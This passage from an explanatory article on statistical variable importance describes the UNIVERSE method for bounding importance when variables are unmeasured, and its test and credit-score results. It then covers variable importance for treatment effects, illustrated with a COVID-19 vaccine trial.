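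Their method, UNIVERSE, gives an interval for a variable's importance to the best function of all the relevant variables, measured or not. Fixing the unmeasured variables at one set of values turns this function into a *sub-model* that uses only the measured ones. The coin example has two sub-models: "predict X1" for U = 0, and "predict whether X1 and X2 differ" for U = 1. The interval takes four steps:

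1. Assume a ceiling on the loss of every sub-model when it predicts for the *whole* population. In the example, each sub-model is always right in its own half and wrong half the time in the other, so the ceiling is 25%. All the sub-models then belong to the Rashomon set of models with a loss no higher than the ceiling, which the analyst can search without knowing U.
2. Raise the ceiling to allow for sampling error. For error rates, the increase is √(ln(C/δ)/(2n)), where C is at least the number of models in the population's Rashomon set and δ is the accepted probability of missing one. With a million models, 10,000 rows and δ = 0.1, this adds about 3 percentage points. The analyst also adds the largest penalty that the search program charges for complexity.
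3. Find the lowest and highest importance in the sample among all the models in this enlarged set.
4. Widen the range at each end by α, the sampling error of the importance estimates, and by τ, the *drift*.

The drift is needed because the analyst can't tell which people belong to which sub-model. Shuffling X1 raises the error rate of "predict X1" from 0 to 50% in its own half of the population, but leaves it at 50% in the other half. The difference of 0.5 between these two rises is the drift. On the whole population, every model with a 25% error rate gives X1 an importance of exactly 0.25, but its importance to the function that knows U is 0.5. Without the drift term, the interval would shrink around the wrong number as the sample grew. The final interval is:

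lowest importance − τ − α to highest importance + τ + α

The interval contains the true importance with probability at least 1 − (δ + γ), where γ is the accepted probability that α is too small. The guarantee also requires every sub-model to belong to the class of models that the analyst searches.

This protection can make the interval much less informative. Suppose X1 in the running example is unmeasured and takes only the values 1 and −1, equally often. The sub-model for X1 = 1 is 1 + 0.6 X3, which is too high by 2 for half the population, so its expected squared error is 3. Always predicting 0 gives a smaller error, 2.36. The enlarged set therefore includes this model, which uses no predictors, and the interval for X3 must include zero even though the permutation importance of X3 is 0.72.

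### Testing UNIVERSE

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four data sets about criminal reoffending, college dropout, credit and wine quality. They split each data set in half and fitted a small decision tree to each half, without letting the second tree use the first tree's features. They then replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions, so the true importance was known. They hid which half each row came from, and this served as the unmeasured variable.

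They drew samples of 100 to 500,000 rows, with 100 repetitions at each size. The full intervals contained the true importance more often than the 80% target on all four data sets. Intervals without all the adjustments could fall well below that target, most clearly on the reoffending data.

These tests confirm the mathematics but leave out the hardest part of using it, because Donnelly and colleagues gave the method the true loss ceiling and drift, which a real analyst wouldn't know. The artificial outcomes also had no noise once the hidden half was known, while real loan defaults depend partly on luck.

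### Could a bank do without the external risk score?

The credit data cover 10,459 people, and the strongest predictor is the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. Every near-optimal model relied on it. But the data lack variables such as income, so Donnelly and colleagues asked how good such a variable would have to be to replace the score.

The best decision tree had an error rate of 0.29. Even with no drift, the importance interval for the external score reached zero once the analysis allowed sub-models with an error rate of 0.32. A missing feature could therefore remove the need for the score even if its sub-models were right only 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the best current tree. Allowing for drift weakens this requirement further.

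Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other, more interpretable features "could easily replace" the score, but their analysis shows only that the data can't rule out zero importance after a modest allowance for missing variables. Nobody identified such a feature or measured how well it predicts. With no drift, the calculation is also the ordinary range over near-optimal models, corrected for sampling error, so 0.32 is how much accuracy a bank might have to give up if it dropped the score and relied on the other features it already has.

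### Who can supply the two constants?

We can't determine the loss ceiling or the drift from the data, because both depend on an unmeasured variable. Donnelly and colleagues leave it to practitioners to provide a reasonable ceiling, and their theorem treats the drift as known. A credit analyst may have a good idea of how much income matters for repayment without knowing the error rate of a model that holds income fixed and predicts for everyone.

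Researchers who study causal effects face a similar problem and often use *benchmarking*, which *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) describes. They leave out a variable they measured, record how much the results change, and ask whether one they didn't measure could plausibly matter more. For instance, they might ask whether an unmeasured variable could explain more than 5% of the remaining variation in the outcome.

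An analyst could adapt this to UNIVERSE by hiding each measured variable in turn and computing the losses and drift of the resulting sub-models. A lender with income data for some customers could do better by computing both constants for income directly. Benchmarks from measured variables are weaker evidence because the missing variable may matter more than any measured one.

The drift is harder to judge than the ceiling because it concerns how a sub-model's reliance differs between groups that nobody can identify. The credit analysis plots the interval for a range of values of both constants, so readers can see how large the constants must be before the conclusion changes. People who know the subject can then argue about whether such values are realistic.

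Even with the right constants, the result would not be causal. If the unmeasured variable lies on the path from a treatment to the outcome, as the later blood pressure readings do, including it in the target can reduce an effective treatment's importance to zero.

### Building the causal question into the target

Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, measure how much a variable helps to predict a person's *treatment effect* rather than the outcome itself. The treatment effect is a causal quantity, the difference between the person's outcomes with and without treatment. Age might predict very well who falls ill without helping to predict who benefits from a vaccine.

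Morzywołek and colleagues adapt three familiar measures to this question: leave-out importance, a variable's value when used alone, and Shapley importance. Each compares the treatment effects predicted with and without the variable. To interpret the predicted effects causally, they assume ignorability, positivity and *consistency*, which means that a person's observed outcome is the one that goes with the treatment they received.

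Squaring and averaging these comparisons would bring back the breakdown at zero importance. Morzywołek and colleagues keep the sign of each person's difference, smooth the differences over people with similar characteristics, and test whether the resulting function is zero everywhere. With suitable smoothing, the function is zero everywhere only if the original differences are all zero. In simulations with 250 to 2,000 people, the test controlled false positives even when the variables had a correlation of 0.8, but it had low power in small samples.

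With enough data, the test will detect any fixed importance above zero, however small. Morzywołek and colleagues therefore provide a separate confidence interval for the size of the importance. This interval describes the smoothed function, so it doesn't directly give the size of the original differences.

One analysis covered 597 people in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, all with signs of earlier infection. The outcome was the level of antibodies able to neutralize an Omicron strain, measured six weeks after the first dose. The used-alone and Shapley measures gave evidence that country and the level of those antibodies before vaccination predict the vaccine's effect. People who started with lower levels gained more, partly because the body limits how many antibodies it makes.

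The vaccine's estimated effect was highest in Ghana and the United States and lowest in Japan, Kenya and Mexico. Antibody levels in the placebo group were notably higher in the last three countries, possibly because more people there had already caught Omicron. Country may therefore be a proxy for past infection, much as X2 is for X1.

The trial randomized vaccination, but not countries or starting antibody levels. The analysis can support a claim that the vaccine raised antibodies more in people who started with low levels, but it can't show that lowering someone's antibodies before vaccination would make the vaccine work better.
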